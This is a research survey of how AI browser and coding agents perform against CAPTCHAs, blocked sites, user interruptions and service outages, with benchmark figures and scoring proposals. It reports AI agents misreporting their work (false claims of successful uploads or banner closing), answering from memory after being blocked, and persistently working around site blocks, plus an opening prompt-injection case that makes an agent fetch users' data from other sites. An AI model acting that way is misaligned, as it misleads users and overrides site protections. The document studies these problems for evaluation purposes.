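Outside tests of complete products can reveal harm that click counts miss. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers from early 2026. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. In four of the seven, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent fetch data from other sites, possibly including the user's email or bank, even if the agent never clicked an advertisement.

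## CAPTCHAs and blocked access

A website can block an agent before any advertisement loads, by refusing to send the page or by demanding proof that the visitor is human. CAPTCHAs are the best-known way to demand that proof, and most research on blocked access tests whether models can solve them. But solving CAPTCHAs is only part of gaining access, and researchers disagree about whether agents should solve them at all.

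### What a site checks before it shows a puzzle

A site can look for signs that a visitor is a program before it shows a CAPTCHA. It can check whether the visitor's network address belongs to a home or a data centre, and how many requests that address has sent that day. The browser reveals its version, settings and other traits, some of which suggest that a program controls it. The site can also track how the visitor moves, clicks and types. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a site that adds a CAPTCHA before search, login or checkout when the traffic looks like it comes from a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk.

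After these checks, the site may let the visitor in, show a puzzle or refuse access. Akkil and colleagues saw both puzzles and refusals on sites such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, but only some of the time. A visitor who solves the puzzle may still not get in, because the site can also consider how they solved it.

Suppose a site refuses a share $d$ of an agent's visits and shows a puzzle on a share $c$. The agent solves the puzzle with probability $s$, and the site accepts a correct solution with probability $a$. The agent then gets in with probability

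$$(1-d-c)+c\,s\,a.$$

In a hypothetical example, two agents visit a site that accepts 80 percent of correct CAPTCHA solutions. The first agent runs in a data centre, and the site blocks 20 percent of its visits and presents a CAPTCHA on another 40 percent. It solves 90 percent of the CAPTCHAs and gets in on 69 percent of visits. The second runs on a home computer, and the site blocks 1 percent of its visits and presents a CAPTCHA on another 5 percent. It solves only 40 percent of the CAPTCHAs but gets in on 96 percent of visits. If the first agent solved every CAPTCHA, it would still get in on only 72 percent of visits.

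Puzzle benchmarks measure $s$, the chance of solving a puzzle. The other three quantities depend on the site, the network and the browser, so a benchmark score gives little information about how often an agent will gain access to a site.

### Puzzle scores since 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first widely used test of agents on interactive puzzles. It had 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as counting objects or clicking icons in a given order. People solved 93.3 percent. The best agent, Browser Use running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40 percent, and the other eight models solved between 5 and 25 percent. Each agent went through every type once, so 40 percent may mean eight puzzles out of 20, a very small sample.

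Those scores are now out of date. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the easier types every time and a harder one, Bingo, 80 to 90 percent of the time. The team, which overlaps heavily with the one behind Open CaptchaWorld, then designed 27 new kinds of puzzle to keep agents out. People solved nearly all of them, and leading models solved fewer than one in ten. Part of this gap comes from the design, since the team kept the kinds of puzzle that agents failed and people passed. The result shows that such puzzles exist, but not that models are generally poor at CAPTCHAs.

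A user doesn't meet every type of puzzle equally often. MirrorCAPTCHA, a benchmark that appeared at a 2026 conference on computational linguistics, therefore weights its 18 types by how often they occur. If type $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the puzzles on real sites and the agent solves a share $s_j$ of them, the weighted score is

$$\sum_j w_j s_j.$$

The weight given to each CAPTCHA type can greatly affect an agent's score. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaptchaArena* that every Browser Use agent scored zero on six of MirrorCAPTCHA's 18 types, and that the Browser Use framework can't handle some kinds of fine-grained interaction. With equal weights, an agent that failed those six types could score at most 67 percent. If the types were weighted by how often users meet them, and those six made up only 5 percent of puzzles, the maximum would be 95 percent.

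CaptchaArena, from September 2026, is the most recent comparison. It uses the same 20 CAPTCHA types as Open CaptchaWorld but has 4,000 test puzzles. Every model works from screenshots and acts at screen coordinates. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6 percent and GPT-5.4 49.4 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for two people. Newer models have overtaken all three, so these scores probably understate what the strongest agents can do now.

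Success rates varied widely by CAPTCHA type. No model solved more than 12.5 percent of the puzzles in which the visitor selects the right patches of an image, while people solved 73.5 percent. But on ordinary image-recognition grids, people solved 65.5 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 64 percent. A site that used only these grids would turn away about a third of its human visitors on the first try and admit GPT-5.4 on nearly two-thirds of its visits.

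Some low scores also have little to do with seeing or reasoning. Before special training, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 11.4 percent of the puzzles and submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. After training on 12,000 of CaptchaArena's puzzles, it submitted nearly every time and solved 70.5 percent. Further training, with rewards from the puzzle's own checker, raised that to 71.7 percent, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer evidently doesn't need a very large model to solve CAPTCHAs, so the current scores of general-purpose models are a poor guide to how long these puzzles will keep agents out.

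### Right answers with the wrong actions

Song and colleagues come closest to testing more than whether a model gets the answer right. They gave eight models ten types of puzzle, first on clean pages and then on pages cluttered with irrelevant or misleading content. For eight of the types, they also ran a version that accepts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fit the expected way of solving the puzzle. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of the five strongest models solved. The last two columns cover those same eight types.

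| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Eight types, answer only | Eight types, answer and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Checking actions as well as answers lowered every score in the table by at least 24 points and changed the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from first to third. On puzzles that involved restoring a scrambled picture, it solved 96.5 percent when only the answer counted and none when its actions counted too. The drop to zero suggests that its usual method broke one of the rules every time, not that it had become worse at solving the puzzle.

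These results support the idea that solving puzzles is different from gaining access, but the best model's 45 percent doesn't estimate how often it would get into a working site. Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and say that they don't reproduce a working site's full bot detection. The main results cover only models, so they don't show how many people the same rules would reject. Zhang and colleagues note that agents in CaptchaArena act in separate steps, such as one click at one point, which leaves out the continuous mouse movements that behavioural detectors examine.

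### What five agents did when a site blocked them

CAPTCHA-solving tests start with the puzzle on the screen, whereas an agent in a live run meets it in the middle of a task and has to decide what to do about it. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) observed this on the open web in *BrowserArena*. They asked paid volunteers to submit tasks, showed them two agents' attempts at each, and had them vote for the better one. The volunteers also marked individual steps as right or wrong and explained the errors. All the agents used the Browser Use harness, but each ran a different model.

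The team kept 109 of these comparisons and used language models to group the comments. CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation to a website were recurring problems. One grouping method classified 15 of 218 pieces of feedback as CAPTCHA or verification failures. Another found 29 cases of blocked access, a broader category that also includes errors for sending too many requests. In one run, an agent looking for the typing site TypeRacer failed Google's CAPTCHA five times in a row and never reached the site.

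To study blocking more closely, the team wrote 220 tasks for Expedia, a travel site that reliably showed the agents a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the record of each run and listed the agent's responses. The next table gives three of the more ordinary ones. An agent could try several in one run.

| Model | Looked for another link through Google | Reloaded the page | Went to a different website |
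|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 28% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 9% | 15% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often gave up on Expedia and looked elsewhere, while o4-mini nearly always kept trying to reach Expedia itself. It used every kind of workaround on the team's list at least once, including some that no other model tried.

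Anupam and colleagues suggest, based on o4-mini's wide range of attempts, that it is better at getting around CAPTCHAs. Their table doesn't show this, because it counts attempts, not successes. A wide range of attempts could also mean that none of them worked. A site owner would also be unlikely to consider o4-mini the best-behaved of the five, because it keeps trying different ways in.

Going to a different website is also hard to judge. Every task said "on Expedia", so an agent that took a hotel price from another site did not do what the user asked. The user may still be glad to have the price if the agent says where it came from, but otherwise may try to book at a price Expedia doesn't offer.

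The list of 14 responses has no entry for asking the user for help or for stopping and reporting the block. The harness let an agent end a task and mark it as unsuccessful, but the study's results don't show how often any of the five models did this, even though it may be the response that matters most to users.

### Banners that cover the page

For pop-up banners, the team used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. The judge recorded whether each agent noticed the notice, whether it closed it, and whether it said that it had finished the task:

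| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Said it had finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

DeepSeek-R1 can't process screenshots and never detected the banner, yet it reported success far more often than the other models. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misled users about closing the banner, but nobody checked whether its answers were right. It worked from a list of elements in the page's code, which may still include headlines that the banner covers on screen. Some of its 43 reports of success may therefore have been true. R1 also ranked first in the volunteers' votes, which is hard to explain if it usually failed, although 109 comparisons among five models are too few to establish a firm ranking.

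The other four models could see the banner and mostly failed to close it. This fits SusBench's finding that an agent using screenshots can get stuck on an obstacle that is easier to handle through the page's code. But these models also received the list of elements, so the screenshot may have drawn their attention to a banner they could have ignored.

Volunteers had complained that agents sometimes guessed a site and went straight to it when a search would have been faster. The team tested this by giving each model 100 trivia questions and found little direct navigation. Agents started with Google in 428 of the 500 runs, answered directly in nine and went straight to Wikipedia in one. The other 62 runs failed. The complaint may not apply to these questions because, unlike many of the volunteers' tasks, they didn't name a website. But the agents relied heavily on Google, and a block there,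 as in the TypeRacer run, can stop a task that has nothing to do with Google.

All three follow-up tests used models from 2025, one harness and one network. Anupam and colleagues acknowledge that agents in another set-up might encounter CAPTCHAs on different sites. The figures for each model are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful because volunteers can point out problems that a benchmark's designers did not think to include.

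### Sixteen unreachable sites

*WebFovea*, an October 2026 report on a browsing agent of the same name, shows how much blocked access can change a success rate. The agent came second in a competition based on WebRetriever, a benchmark of questions that agents must answer by operating live websites. Before the competition, its developer tested it on 100 public tasks and classified each task by its best result across all runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. Sixteen were on sites that the developer's network couldn't reach, and 13 had the outdated or differently defined reference answers mentioned earlier. Most of the rest involved charts, unusual controls, image CAPTCHAs or wrong decisions by the agent.

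The same 55 correct answers can give three success rates:

| Tasks counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 55% |
| Without the 16 on unreachable sites | 65% |
| Without those and the 13 with outdated or differently defined answers | up to 77% |

The last figure is an upper limit because some tasks belong to more than one group. All three figures are also higher than any single version of the agent would have scored, since they use the best of many runs. One version's results on 30 tasks that the developer had set aside allow a cleaner comparison. The sites for five tasks were unreachable, and the agent answered 13 of the other 25 correctly. Its score was 52 percent excluding the five unreachable tasks and 43 percent including them. The same version scored 46 percent in the official test, which used different tasks and ran from the organisers' network.

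Excluding tasks with wrong reference answers is easier to justify than excluding tasks with unreachable sites, because only the wrong answers are faults in the test itself. A site may be unreachable because it blocks automated visitors, serves only certain countries or is down. Reporting a single rate of 77 percent would combine a correction to the test with an assumption about the user's connection.

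In a more worrying case from the agent's logs, an early version of WebFovea hit a CAPTCHA and then answered the question from memory. Later versions were instructed to answer only from what they had seen during the session, or to submit an empty answer. A check of the answer alone would have counted the task as a success if the remembered answer had matched the reference. WebRetriever also requires evidence that the agent reached the right page, which is a good defence against this.

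### Whether an agent should solve the puzzle

Luo and colleagues argue that solving CAPTCHAs without help "must become a core capability" if agents are to finish tasks on real sites. The puzzles are common on shopping, ticketing and login pages, where people gain the most from handing over a chore. If a user has an account and wants to buy a ticket, it seems pointless for the agent to stop at a check aimed at ticket touts and spammers. Zhang and colleagues add that a CAPTCHA is a compact test of computer use in general, because the agent must read a page, decide, act on exactly the right spot and check the result. This reason applies even if no agent ever solves a CAPTCHA outside the laboratory.

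Akkil and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it "unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. Site operators use CAPTCHAs to check that a person is present, so an agent that solves one falsely indicates that a person is there, whatever the user's intentions. Operators can't tell a customer's agent from one that creates fake accounts, since both would solve the puzzle the same way.

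The second argument seems stronger where a person is available to solve the CAPTCHA, because the agent gains little by solving it and the site loses its protection. It is weaker when the user has asked for something to happen overnight, though the user's convenience still doesn't show that the site has agreed. The general argument from Zhang and colleagues holds on either view, but it supports testing agents on puzzles that the researchers host themselves, as CaptchaArena does, rather than giving agents credit for getting past a live site's defences.

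Benchmarks reward agents for solving CAPTCHAs that site operators want them to fail. A 50 percent pass rate is a middling score for an agent, but Liu and colleagues argue that it is a critical failure for a site, because one success can be enough for an attacker to reach sensitive data. As agents get better at CAPTCHAs, site operators have a reason to use harder ones or to rely more on the checks that come before the puzzle, so high scores today could contribute to more blocking later.

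### Sites that know who is visiting

Much of this dispute would disappear if agents could identify themselves and site owners could specify which agents they admit. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, would provide a way for agents to identify themselves. The company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs its requests with a matching secret key. The site can then check that a request came from that company's agent. Without a signature, any program can use another program's name.

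A signature proves who an agent is, but the site still has to decide whether to admit it, limit what it can do or turn it away. It also doesn't show that a particular customer approved a particular purchase. In the formula for access, identification could lower $d$ and $c$, the chances of being refused or challenged, on a site that welcomes agents, but it could raise $d$ to 100 percent on a site that doesn't. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would then favour an agent that hides what it is, so testers need to record whether the agent identified itself.

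The law on permission is also unsettled. In the best-known case, Amazon is suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for users. A court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order in August (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

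Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned a temporary order and did not end the lawsuit. It lifted a ban on Perplexity's agent but did not order Amazon to let the agent in. A tester therefore can't treat a CAPTCHA as proof that an agent's visit is unlawful, or the ruling as permission for the agent to get past one. A tester using a copied site can avoid this uncertainty by stating the site's policy on agents and grading against it.

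### Four ways to score a blocked task

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a CAPTCHA blocks 20 of them. Three invented agents are equally good at everything else, and complete three-quarters of the tasks they can reach. Agent A tries to solve the puzzles and succeeds on 12. Agent B always asks the user to solve them, and the user does. Agent C always stops and reports the block. Their scores depend almost entirely on the rule:

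| Scoring rule | A solves | B asks the user | C stops and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks count, with no human help | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Finished tasks count, but only a person may solve the puzzle | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| The same, with full credit for an honest stop | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Blocked tasks don't count | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first rule gives A credit for doing what some sites explicitly try to prevent. It also scores B and C as equal failures, although B would have finished more tasks if someone had been there to answer.

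The second rule rewards handover, in which the agent stops so that the user can do a step, as OpenAI trained its agent to do at a CAPTCHA. Akkil and colleagues also allow human help, but they don't grade the agent's request for it, which a test of handover would need to do. An agent that asks for help on every page would never miss a CAPTCHA, but it would save the user little work, so the tester should count unnecessary requests as well as missed ones. The agent also has to resume properly, which may be difficult if the user takes five minutes to reply and the puzzle or the shopping basket has expired.

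Handing the CAPTCHA to the user doesn't guarantee access either. If the agent's browser runs in a data centre, the site may still refuse the visit after the user solves the puzzle correctly. The agent should then stop, so a test needs to give some credit for stopping.

The third rule, full credit, is too generous when the user could have helped. It scores C higher than B even though B completed 15 more tasks, because B gets no credit for the five reachable tasks that it failed after the puzzle, while C gets credit for those five without attempting them. Full credit is easier to defend when nothing could have got the agent in, and WebTailBench uses it this way for obstacles outside the agent's control.

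No credit at all causes a different problem. Suppose a blocked agent could guess the answer from memory and would be right with probability $r$. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer nothing and an honest stop $h$ points, then stopping earns more on average only when

$$h>r.$$

When $h$ is zero, any chance of guessing correctly makes guessing the better strategy. Such a rule rewards answering from memory, as the early version of WebFovea did. A tester can raise $h$, deduct points for answers without evidence, or check which pages the agent saw. Checking the pages is the most reliable option, because $r$ differs between questions and the tester rarely knows it.

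The fourth rule, exclusion, makes all three agents look the same, which is reasonable when comparing their other skills. Many benchmarks apply it before anyone runs an agent. Online-Mind2Web, a live-web benchmark, leaves out sites protected by CAPTCHAs, and VisualWebArena hosts all its own sites. But if CAPTCHAs are most common on shopping and login pages, as Luo and colleagues say, exclusion also removes many of the tasks that people most want an agent to do. The remaining tasks may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs, which would bias the scores further.

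No single rate can treat all three agents fairly. It is more informative to report four counts for each agent: tasks it finished alone, tasks it finished with the user's help, tasks it stopped and truthfully reported as unfinished, and tasks it got wrong or made up. In the example, A would have 69 tasks finished alone, including nine after solving a CAPTCHA. B would have 60 finished alone and 15 with help, and C would have 60 finished alone and 20 stopped and truthfully reported. A company whose customers are at their screens could then choose B, and one that forbids its software to solve CAPTCHAs could rule out A.

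## Records from agents in use

Whether an agent should hand a CAPTCHA to the user depends partly on whether the user is available to solve it. Only records of agents in use can show how often users are available, or give a value for $p_c$, the share of real tasks in which a given condition occurs. These records are fairly good for interruptions of coding agents but poor for almost everything else.

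### How often users interrupt

Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

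Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

Both figures can rise together because approval and interruption are partly substitutes. A user who reviews every action before it runs can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt, but once approval is turned off, the user has to interrupt to stop a bad action. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

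Longer turns could produce the same pattern without any closer monitoring. Suppose a user interrupts with the same small probability $h$ at every action. The chance of an interruption in a turn of $n$ actions is then

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If $h$ is 1 percent, the chance of an interruption is 4.9 percent in a turn of five actions and 9.6 percent in a turn of ten. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the agent took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. That study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used Claude Code, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible. Interruption rates per action would help decide between the two explanations. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who disliked the agent probably left before reaching 750 sessions.

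A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, a rate of 5 percent per turn would mean that 19 percent of sessions had at least one, and a rate of 9 percent would mean that 31 percent did. The true shares are probably lower, because a user who interrupts once is likely to interrupt again in the same session. Still, a benchmark without user interruptions omits a fairly common event.

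The later study covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but its main text doesn't update the rates of interruption or automatic approval. It also excludes sessions in which other software runs Claude Code, although Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity. Those sessions may run with no one watching, so the rates above shouldn't be applied to them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's figures, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

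Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with questions in only about 3 percent of turns. The two sources differ in their users and classification methods, and the published figures don't show which difference explains the gap.

### Why users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table sets the five most common published reasons beside the nearest experiments.

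| Reason for interrupting | Share | Nearest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Additions and revisions in InterruptBench |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Requests to hurry, tested on reasoning models without tools |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No close match |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No close match |
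| To change the requirements | 5% | Revisions in InterruptBench, new messages in OSWorld 2.0 |

The five reasons add up to 68 percent, and the published list doesn't cover the rest.

The first row only partly matches the experiments. In InterruptBench, users complete or correct their own requests. A Claude Code user may instead correct the agent, for example because it has misread how a program works. The agent then has to find out which of its earlier steps depended on the mistake, and the user may not identify them.

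Impatience and early satisfaction account for 31 percent of interruptions, about as many as missing context and corrections, but researchers have hardly tested them. Asking a reasoning model to hurry is a poor substitute for stopping an agent whose command has hung, because thinking faster won't make the command respond. The agent has to notice that nothing is happening and try something else.

When a user has had enough help, the agent should stop and leave the work in a usable state. A checker that looks only for the finished task would count this as a failure. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that a language model had rated least successful. In one of the two most common patterns, an interruption ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful. Some of those users had presumably given up, and others may have solved the problem themselves, but a transcript that ends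 at the interruption doesn't show which.

This uncertainty also affects Anthropic's percentages. Claude inferred the reasons from the surrounding conversation, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the sessions by hand. All the sessions come from one company's product, and most involve programming, where people can test the agent's work as it goes. Someone watching an agent book a hotel might interrupt mostly at the payment page. The reasons therefore help identify which interruptions are missing from the experiments, but not how much weight a benchmark for browsing agents should give each one.

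### Corrections after the agent has finished

Developers in the SWE-chat data pushed back after 45.7 percent of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Baumann and colleagues define pushback as a correction, a rejection or a report of failure made after the agent has stopped. So developers usually correct an agent between turns. The main InterruptBench test covers the less common case, in which a user sends a message during a task, and it inserts that message 60 percent of the way through.

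A late correction is easier for the agent in that no payment or file change is in progress, but it may be harder because the agent has had time to build more on the mistake. Most of these users also kept the same goal. They changed direction in 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0 percent of the others.

Anthropic attributes 12 percent of the cases in which Claude Code stopped itself to missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11 percent to requests for approval. Agents in use evidently ask people for access, whereas OpenAI's instructions for the OSWorld test discouraged such requests.

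### How teams test the agents they run

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that many companies that run agents don't use a benchmark. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of two versions given to different users. The other five teams built their own sets. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question, 74 percent had people check the agent's output, and 52 percent used a language model to judge it.

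These teams also limited what could go wrong. In 68 percent of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave the agent a predefined workflow. One team's agent investigates technical incidents and writes reports for engineers. It can't change the systems it investigates, so it can't repeat a harmful action after a lost reply.

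A predictable benchmark may resemble deployment more closely for such an agent than for one that shops on the open web, because the teams have made deployment more predictable, much as benchmark designers do with their tests. Unpredictable conditions could still matter, since they may be one reason the teams restrict their agents.

Pan and colleagues describe three recurring reliability problems: tests that cover too few cases, more wrong answers as tasks become complex, and difficulty connecting agents to older systems with strict security rules. They don't list outages, but 11 of 29 survey respondents named "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, which could include outages. Teams may also treat a failed server as an ordinary engineering problem and not mention it when asked about agents.

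The sample favours systems that work. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and a project that failed because its tools were unreliable would probably never have reached production. Few teams have reached production anyway. In a survey for Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), only 95 of 1,837 respondents said they had agents live in production. Cleanlab sells software for making AI systems more reliable, but the figure helps explain why studies of deployed agents are small.

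### How often services fail

Several groups have measured failures in services that agents depend on, but they counted different things. Uptrends' *The State of API Reliability 2025* (2025) uses monitoring checks of APIs at more than 400 companies. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's status data for the Claude API. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyses calls to language models from more than a thousand Datadog customers.

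Two other studies checked MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested servers from one online marketplace every week for three months. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for servers and looked for them again about three days later. Finally, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, examined 52,953 shell calls, the commands that coding agents ran for six developers.

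| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uptrends | Downtime of company APIs, early 2025 | 0.54% |
| Uptime Institute | Downtime of the Claude API, 90 days to late April 2026 | about 0.95% |
| Datadog | Failed calls to language models | 5% in February 2026, 2% in March |
| Yang and colleagues | Shell calls that reached a time limit | 0.15% |
| Liu and colleagues | Listed MCP servers that didn't work | 27.3% in week 1, 48.0% in week 12 |
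| *Exposed by Design* | MCP servers unreachable about three days later | 41.6% |

For an established API, outages look rare. An agent that spends a few minutes using one service has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of finding it down. Making ten calls to that service hardly changes the chance, because the calls either all fall within an outage or all miss it. If the agent needs ten separate services that fail independently, the chance that at least one is down is

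$$1-0.9946^{10}\approx 5.3\%.$$

Experimenters who injected faults into 20 or 40 percent of calls therefore tested far worse conditions than these. Even if every affected task failed, outages at this rate would lower the average success rate by at most about half a percentage point with one service and five points with ten. That is probably too little to explain a large gap between benchmark scores and results in use, though a single outage during a payment could be expensive.

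The 0.54 percent figure probably understates how often an agent has problems. Companies presumably give their own monitoring service access, so its checks wouldn't encounter a CAPTCHA or an expired login. An agent can also exceed the rate limit of an API that is working normally.

The figures for MCP servers are much worse, but they aren't weighted by use, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much as a popular service. *Exposed by Design* attributes much of the turnover to temporary deployments on shared hosting, and a sensible user would probably not build a workflow on those. Still, the results suggest that permanent faults are common among published tools. An agent that picks servers from a marketplace by itself would need to cope with many that no longer work.

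Working servers change too. Liu and colleagues found from the release histories of 515 servers that developers had later modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. When they simulated such changes, GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell by 13.7 percent. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) also found that most reported faults involve set-up or a mismatch between the server, its tools and the program that uses them. Practitioners who answered its survey had encountered every type of fault it listed, and no single type dominated.

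### When the model itself is unavailable

The failures in Datadog's data affect the agent differently from a broken tool. If a hotel site is down, the model can decide to wait or try another site. But if the model's own API rejects a call, the model can't make that decision, so the harness has to retry or save the task for later. The experiments on failing tools leave the model running, so they don't test this kind of failure.

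Rate-limit errors also fell quickly, from 3 percent of all calls in February 2026 to about 0.7 percent in March. They made up about 60 percent of errors in February and almost a third of a smaller total in March. A test fixed at either month's rate would have been wrong by a factor of more than four for the other month. Because the data counts calls rather than tasks, one short delay may appear as several errors if a harness retries a refused call three times.

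### From a failed call to a failed task

A failed API call often does no lasting harm. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the business software ServiceNow and found similar rates of API errors in successful and failed tasks, which suggests that the agent usually recovered. A raw error count would therefore exaggerate the damage. However, the errors included the agent's own faulty requests, which an agent can fix more easily than an outage.

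A log can also miss serious failures. Yang and colleagues found only 81 shell calls that reached a time limit, and in 27 of them the agent had written a loop to wait for unfinished work. But a time limit catches only commands that take too long. In separate tests, the team closed the keyboard input and ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question. Eighteen reported success without doing what was requested, and would look like successes in a log of ordinary use.

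Users' complaints reveal some of these failures, but often not the cause. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 cases in 20,574 coding sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Some of the sessions are also in SWE-chat, so this is not fully independent evidence. In 22.6 percent of the cases, the agent had misreported its work, for example by falsely claiming that an upload or a deployment had succeeded. For nearly half of those false reports, the log didn't show why. Silent tool failures could have caused some of them.

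Only 2.9 percent of the cases involved errors in running commands or tools. That category includes the agent's own mistakes, such as a wrong file path, so the figure isn't an outage rate. The method also leaves out failures that the developer didn't complain about, such as a server error that the agent waited out or a mistake that nobody noticed.

The outcome of an error depends partly on the user. Anthropic's later study looked at sessions that "hit trouble", meaning an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19 percent of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Anthropic cautions that experts get into trouble less often and on harder problems, so the groups aren't directly comparable. The category also combines server outages with bugs in the user's own program, so it can't show how many sessions outages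 ruined.

### Who holds the missing records

None of these datasets traces an outage or an unexpected page from the first failed call to what the user finally got. A detailed incident report could do that for a single case, showing, for instance, that a booking site timed out, the agent paid again, and the customer discovered the second charge a week later. A collection of such reports still wouldn't show how often these failures happen, because it would have the same reporting bias as bug reports.

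The records needed to calculate how often agents encounter these conditions are spread among several companies. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it can't do the same for agents its customers build, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Those customers are better placed to keep complete records. Website operators know which visits they blocked, but often can't tell a customer's agent from a scraper.

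The gap in these records is widest for browsing agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. None of the studies of deployed agents reports how often agents encountered CAPTCHAs, intrusive advertisements or pages that changed during a task. A company that runs a browsing agent could publish how many tasks involved each of these problems and how many of those tasks the agent still completed, without revealing anyone's browsing history.

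## What a realistic test would have to model

If companies published how often their agents met server errors, CAPTCHAs and similar problems, testers could combine those figures with experimental results to estimate success in use. They would first sort tasks by the condition each one meets, with one group for tasks in which nothing goes wrong. If condition $c$ covers a share $p_c$ of use, and the agent succeeds on a share $s_c$ of those tasks, its expected success in use is

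$$S_{\text{use}}=\sum_c p_c\,s_c,$$

where the shares $p_c$ add up to one.

Experiments estimate $s_c$, but $p_c$ is mostly unknown, and the settings in fault experiments don't supply it. Chen and colleagues write that their setting is "not an estimate of real API failure rates", and Iannillo and colleagues chose by hand how long a delay lasts (30 seconds) and how quickly an intermittent fault clears.

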